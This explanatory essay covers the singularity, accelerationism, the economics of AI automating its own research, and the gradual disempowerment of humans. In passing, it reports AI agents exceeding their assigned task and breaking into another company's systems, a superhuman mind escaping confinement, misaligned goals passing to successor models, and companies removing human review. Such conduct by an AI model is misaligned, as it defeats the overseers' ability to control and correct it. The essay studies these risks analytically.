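# Whether AI could cause a singularity that leaves humans subordinate, and the arguments for accelerating AI anyway

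## What a singularity is and what it would mean for humans to be subordinate

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than humans drive technological change too fast for humans to follow or direct. The idea dates from the early decades of electronic computing. In its usual form, AI systems become better than people at designing AI systems, each generation designs a more capable one, and the machines soon surpass people by so much that people no longer control events. Humans might then become subordinate, a term that covers depending on the machines, losing their say in decisions, and being replaced by them altogether.

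Many people who take this prospect seriously want AI development slowed or stopped. Others want it to go faster. Some of them would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Some point to the people who will die of diseases that a more capable AI might cure, and some think that nobody can hold the technology back, so restraint would only affect who develops it first.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, worked out the central argument in a series of papers. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and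 ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The version that people still quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

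Writers today mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

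*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument in three premises: there will be AI at the human level; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to do it, or active prevention. The argument therefore leaves open whether people could decide to prevent a singularity and succeed.

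The argument depends most on its last premise. A machine that can design a better machine may still need a long time to do it, and the improvement may be small. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much slower than many enthusiasts expect. Good himself acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely.

Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but need not get smarter. Either could happen without the other. If processors double in speed with every two years of design work, and human-level AI systems take over the designing, those systems will run twice as fast after two years. The next doubling will then take one year, the one after it six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, when speed would become infinite if there were no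 physical limits. There are, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human thought runs anywhere near them.

### What Vinge added

The word "singularity" came up in a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Von Neumann had in mind ordinary technological progress accelerating until human affairs as we know them could not continue. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and made it widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which argued that superhuman intelligence was the essence of a singularity. He thought that progress without it would produce only a glut of riches, while superhuman intelligence would bring the world to a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

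Besides a single thinking computer, Vinge listed three routes to the singularity: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Later writers have used the word both more loosely and more strictly than this. The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of machines, and the break comes when machines far more intelligent than people firmly control human destiny.

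### Speed is one claim and control is another

That version combines a claim about how fast machines will improve with a claim about who will end up in charge. The second claim needs its own argument, although the two are often made together. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), for example, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

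Good treated a singularity and human subordination as separate questions. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an explosion in machine intelligence would "clearly" occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Whether it led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend, he thought, on how the machines handled the problem, and the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition often omitted when the line is quoted.

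Good opens the same 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent a machine takeover. The note did not change his account of the explosion itself.

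Vinge thought Good's proviso hopeless. A superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since rabbits had no hand in designing humans or in choosing what humans want. Vinge had better arguments for the same conclusion. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find some piece of "helpful advice" that set it free. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. (He held besides that nobody could prevent a singularity, which is a further claim again.)

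Humans could also lose control without an explosion. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that AI could take many decades or even centuries to become dominant. Fast progress would not have to concentrate power in a single system either, because a whole economy of machines might grow quickly together.

Vinding's larger complaint is that "dominated by AI" covers a huge range of futures. The AI could be machine-learning software, emulations of human brains, or people who have upgraded their own brains so far that most of their intelligence counts as artificial. "Dominated" is also vague. An elected government is mostly in power in its country, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. AI systems might hold most of the authority in something like a democracy, or have unlimited power, and the arrangement might differ by region.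 Someone who predicts AI dominance has therefore said little about how people would live under it.

### Dependence, disempowerment and replacement

Dependence means that people cannot do without AI systems, even if they still formally command them. In a country where AI systems balance the electricity grid, route food deliveries and run hospital schedules, a minister might have the legal authority to switch them off. But if no one were left who could do the work by hand, using that authority would bring blackouts and empty shops within days.

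The minister's position is awkward, but she may still be able to swap one system for another or change what the systems aim at. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not count dependence alone as disempowerment, because people who depend on AI may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Disempowerment means that people no longer have an effective say in what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild form that would look like a boom. The economy grows quickly, and people live well on investments or a basic income although their labour earns almost nothing. Yet nearly all economic activity serves the AI systems themselves, which build vast computing facilities and run calculations that no human understands. Even if nobody is poorer than today,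 people can no longer direct resources to their own ends. In the harsher form, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees. It also depends on whose goals are at issue and how important those goals are, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes three mechanisms: AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in settling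 humanity's future.

Replacement means that AI systems take humanity's place, and humans die out or become negligible. Vinge sketched one such world, in which larger minds still use components of roughly human ability. Some of these components only process signals. Others are quite human-like but so devoted to one task that they would seem mentally ill today. None of them need be flesh and blood, and they might be the closest thing to a human that remains.

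An argument for one of these outcomes can fail completely for another. Evidence that hospitals cannot run without AI supports a claim about dependence but does little to support one about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an extinction argument must explain why every last population dies, although people live far apart and rely on infrastructure to very different extents. An argument for permanent disempowerment must instead explain why people could never regain their influence. The three outcomes also need not occur in order, since a sudden takeover could wipe out people who had never come to depend on AI.

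A value judgement about one form of subordination also does not carry over to the others. Someone might accept dependence on AI as people accept dependence on electricity, feel torn about a comfortable life in which humans have no say, and still regard the replacement of humans as the worst possible outcome.

### Versions of accelerationism

Accelerationism is the view that technological progress, here AI progress, should go faster, but its supporters differ sharply on why. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that leaves humanity behind, an outcome he did not regret. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote a manifesto for a left-wing version in 2013. They wanted to use the technology that capitalism had produced, especially automation, to create a society with less work, and did not plan to replace humans. Effective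 accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions, and some care more about intelligence spreading than about whether humans are the ones who have it. Others make a humanitarian case for faster AI, often without calling it accelerationism. They want cures and higher living standards, and they do not welcome replacement. This separates them from successionists, who think AI taking humanity's place would be good or acceptable, though both groups may oppose the same regulation.

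### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now beats the best humans in some fields where a computer can check the answers, such as competitive programming. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel estimates that current systems work about ten times as fast as a human. According to OpenAI's figures, AI has not yet fully automated even the smaller tasks of AI research. Most progress in robotics is also still to come, and no publicly known system is a superintelligence in the sense given above. Smith expects steady progress alone to make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years.

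### Four questions

A person can expect an intelligence explosion and welcome it, or doubt that one will happen and still fear that humans will slowly lose influence. People in this debate disagree on four questions.

1. Will progress explode? Good thought so. Thorstad replies that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

2. Would humans lose control? Vinge thought that they would, because nobody could confine a superhuman machine. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a gradual route that needs no sudden jump in ability.

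3. Would that be bad? This is a question of value, and forecasts cannot settle it. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, and the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* maintains that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome. For Kulveit and colleagues, losing the power to direct resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards held up.

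4. Would delay help? Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress without ending it, usually so that alignment research can catch up. Smith reckons that halving the speed would move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doubts that alignment research could make it safe even then.

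## Whether AI could accelerate its own development beyond human control

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much work each improvement would take. Researchers now have some data on this, because AI companies use AI systems for a growing share of the work of building new ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this automation could lead to an explosion and concludes that one is possible, based on evidence it calls preliminary and sometimes mixed. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

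They focus on software, meaning an AI system's algorithms, code, training data and methods. Better chips could also contribute to an intelligence explosion, but chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately.

### How the feedback loop works

The loop begins when AI systems take over research tasks from people. A company with a system as good as an expert researcher can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that number from OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million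 if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power as today's, and they may need more.

This enlarged workforce then improves the software. Some improvements let the same chips run more copies of a system, and others make each copy more capable. Either way, the company gains research labour without buying more chips, and it can apply that labour to the next improvement. If AI did all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

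Technologies have helped to improve themselves before. The writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic about a sudden takeoff, has pointed out that chip companies use computers to design better chips, and this has produced steady progress rather than an explosion. Chan and colleagues reply that chips only assist the engineers. As AI systems take over more of the researchers' work, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research, and at full automation it speeds up all of it.

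### Whether the research gets harder too quickly

Adding researchers does not speed up progress if the remaining problems get harder at the same rate. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by enormously increasing research staff and spending, because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

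Economists express this balance as the returns to research effort, r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research put into it doubles. Suppose a company has fully automated its research and its stock of chips stays fixed. Since the software does the research, doubling its quality doubles the amount of research done each month. But each doubling of quality requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The company therefore has 2^(1/r) times as much research to do and does it twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

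If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take:

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 20.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |

If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing, and if r is exactly 1, progress stays steady. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings would fit into about 4.8 times the length of the first, or 58 months if the first takes 12. Physical limits rule that out, so r must drop below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

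Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general formula, in which software quality A improves at the rate A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the amount of research labour, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. In this model r equals λ divided by β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. This matches the table only when λ is 1, but the dividing line is r = 1 for any value of λ.

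The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 studied the history of three fields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

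That calculation assumes full automation, no other obstacles, and a constant r. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1, and in one of them it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The average λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that researchers duplicate work. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

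The data behind r have weaknesses of their own:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. A count that is too narrow misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed, and one that is too broad includes people who did not.
- Computing power grew very fast in the same years. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to better software may have depended on having more chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock.
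- The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply a trained model runs.
- Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. Including them could raise r.

Economists have also tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and AI software improves far faster than that already.

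### Chips, data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Even with r above 1, a shortage of something other than labour, most likely computing power, could prevent an explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would be of limited use if most of them had to wait for chips.

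In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu found, from the limited data available, that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, because they would make training runs and experiments more efficient to the same degree. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and further research might make this more reliable.

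Limited computing power might also reduce the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by either T or the efficiency of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If T stays fixed, better algorithms help only until their efficiency reaches T.

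Data could run short as well. Companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet, and its supply is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having a model make many attempts at a problem, using a computer to check which ones succeed, and training the model on the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in these two areas, where answers are easy to check. AI research largely shares this advantage, since an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether it performs better. Biology often lacks it, because checking an answer may require a slow or expensive experiment.

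Some research tasks may take longer to automate than others, and a few could hold up the whole process. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Other tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training it is good at and progress then stalls on the others.

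People often name judging which experiments are worth running as a task that AI will find hard, but the evidence is changing. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, the models it had released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and its Mythos Preview model did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In a theoretical study of both software and hardware, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that an explosion could happen even if AI found some tasks hard, provided that automation advanced quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

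Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more, however many researchers are available. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how such delays limit the feedback loop. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the factor by which a gain in AI's research ability multiplies in the next round of development. Gains build on one another if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month development cycle, a gain can at most double every six months, even if the company has unlimited research labour. Companies could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though it is unclear how far they could take this.

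### What AI companies have measured so far

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of the company's approved code that AI had written rose from low single digits to over 80%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 model fails at some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

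These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the research goes, because people still have to assign the tasks, check the results and redo what failed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that AI has not reached full self-improvement and may never do so.

The best way to measure a speedup is a randomised trial, which randomly allows or forbids AI for each task. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran one with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, which METR (2026) described in February, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers no longer wanted to work without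 AI and the trial did not include their tasks.

Workers report larger gains in surveys. In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much. But people are poor judges of this. In the 2025 trial, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and found the sample small, the questions too coarse and the framing flawed.

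Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) gives a central estimate that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up anything else. Under a standard economic formula, their total output would then be the square root of eight, or about 2.83, times what it was before. This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work, but it falls if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Allowing for longer code in a version of the model that separates important code from less important code lowers the figure to between 1.84 and 2.08.

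Overall AI progress speeds up by less than this because it depends on chips as well as researchers. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Kwa calculates that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5. Anthropic believed doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood interprets as a factor of about 40. Because these estimates differ so much, a measured gain in productivity is not enough by itself to tell how close an explosion is.

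### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Two economics papers from autumn 2026 try to answer this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to raise research output by at least 15%.

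The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude's score rose 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, and Opus 4.8. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported were accurate, each point would have added about 9%. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would mean about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Ho has estimated that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of model development. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues themselves stress that each point seems to be adding more than it used to. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its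 research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that other models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and in his model a large number of weak systems cannot make up for a task that none of them can do. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, because if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

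He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to exceed 1. The 95% interval for capability extends down to 0.60. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input, 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. The model leaves out the need for chips for experiments and training, which is among the main reasons to doubt an explosion, so the 49% should not be read as a forecast of its probability. The runs are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

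### The broader case against an explosion

Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, while fast growth in most things eventually stops. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

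Thorstad finds little in the philosophical literature to show that AI would be an exception. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited Turing, who achieved much more as a designer than an average person could have. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

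The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He suggested several reasons why improvement might stay easy, including that an AI system could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would make a system better, but points out that humanity already has those books and they have improved its abilities only to a limited extent.

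A related objection is that large increases in computing power have produced modest increases in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power coincided with roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

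Part of this criticism does not apply to the economic models, which include diminishing returns from the start and do not require a unit of intelligence. They also require less growth than Thorstad has in mind. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation amount to a roughly 500-fold improvement in software. An improvement of that size has happened before, since the computing power needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that took seven years of rapidly growing budgets. Software that is 500 times as efficient is not necessarily a mind as far above people as people are above mice. Thorstad's arguments are much stronger against the idea of such a mind than against a burst of very fast progress lasting a year or two.

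Other sceptics accept that AI will improve quickly but doubt that the world will change as fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, whose effects depend on how fast companies and institutions adopt it. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that even an AI able to improve itself could not find out what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to programming, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than a general one. They add that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

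This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform the whole economy within months. It is less reassuring about control, because the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills used in AI research and runs inside a few companies. Those companies could build systems they cannot supervise before most workplaces had changed much.

AI researchers are divided on this question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The sample is not representative, since the interviewers approached 182 people and chose many of them for their work on the subject.

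### Why faster automation could weaken oversight

Human review slows AI self-improvement. If a system can propose, test and adopt an improvement in an hour but a person needs a day to check it, the review takes up most of the time. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that humans would become the bottleneck and that companies would then "try to remove the humans, by all means". Review also keeps people in control, so a company that drops it to gain speed loses that control as well as one of the limits on an intelligence explosion.

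People who stop doing the research may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. A researcher who has not trained a model by hand for two years is less likely to notice a problem in a training run. Companies can use AI systems to check other AI systems, but Chan and colleagues say that doing this reliably is an unsolved problem, and recent systems have been harder to oversee than earlier ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

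The danger grows if AI systems build their own successors. A system with slightly wrong goals could pass them on through the training data it writes or the tests it designs, and the people in charge would have fewer chances to catch the fault with each generation. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that occasional alignment failures might compound, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people could no longer control the systems.

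Outsiders might not see such an acceleration coming. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. Selling access to these systems would help a company's competitors and take up chips that it could use for research.

None of this makes a loss of control inevitable. AI could also speed up safety research, and it could become superhuman in a few fields long before it did so in general, which would give people time to respond. But safety research might not keep up, because improvements in capability are often easier to measure than improvements in alignment. A company can see within hours that a model solves more problems, but it may take much longer to establish that the model will behave well in untested situations.

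### What data would settle the question

Better test results cannot show whether AI's improvement has become self-sustaining. Burtsev points out that money and chips can produce rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop may at first be too slow to notice. Most of the data needed to distinguish the two, if anyone has collected it, is available only inside AI companies.

The most valuable figure companies could publish is the rate at which their software becomes more efficient, because much in both economic papers depends on it. Outsiders have to estimate it from the computing power that companies use to train their models, and there is little reliable data on this after 2024. Companies could also report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which would show how much total research effort has grown and allow better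 estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on the share that goes to running agents.

Experiments could measure how much a shortage of chips would slow automated researchers. A company could randomly assign some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which research managers estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If extra researchers added little without extra chips, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be much less likely.

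To support oversight, Chan and colleagues want companies to report where they use AI systems in important research decisions, who checks the results, how they decide to give the systems a larger role, and what goes wrong. Existing reporting laws either do not properly cover the use of AI inside companies or do not specify which figures companies must disclose.

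## How people could come to depend on AI and lose power without a takeover

People could also lose control of events without an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI improves steadily, most systems do what their owners ask, and no machine tries to seize power. People hand over one task after another because the machines do the work better or more cheaply. After some decades, they can no longer take the tasks back, and companies and governments no longer need people as they once did.

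### The drift into dependence

The idea predates computers. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler thought machines would probably take good care of people, at least while the machines needed people to maintain and reproduce them. In *Erewhon*, he suggested that this care might make people physically weaker, because natural selection would act on them less.

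Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a later version by Theodore Kaczynski, in which humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that obeying them was its only realistic option. Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years. The Washington Post printed his manifesto, FC (1995), *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper published it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later quoted the passage in a book, where Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it before learning who had written it. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

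Kaczynski reasoned that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better than when people decided. Society would become so complex that people could no longer run it intelligently, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. People would lose control without having chosen to, even if the machines had no goal of taking it.

Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds that the pressure would exist even if an AI system shared human values perfectly, because anyone who insisted on making her own decisions would have a worse life than a neighbour who followed the machine's advice. The computer designer Danny Hillis was more relaxed about people merging with robots. He told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is little comfort here, since people would drift into dependence by getting used to each step.

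People can depend on something they do not control and still get what they want from it. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, but they choose the destination, and the airline wants their repeat business. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. So an argument that people would lose power by depending on AI has to explain why the machines, or the institutions using them, would stop serving people. Kaczynski thought no one could guess what machines would do if they made all their own decisions. If a small elite kept control of them instead, he expected ordinary people to lose their freedom or their lives, because the elite would no longer need their work.

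### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work and the thinking, so an institution that neglects them too badly eventually fails. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

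A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work, but AI might be able to do that work too. Firms that insisted on human approval for each decision would lose business to faster rivals. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but not for AI systems. As people came to expect automation, fewer would spend years training for a profession, making it harder to keep humans in it.

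Wages might rise before they collapsed, because the tasks still left to humans would become more valuable. Good pay in the early years would not show that the argument was wrong. Once wages fell, strikes and boycotts would lose most of their force.

States need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. They built schools and extended political rights to get skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to shoot. AI could replace taxpayers, officials and much of the police force, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might need an AI system's help to challenge them.

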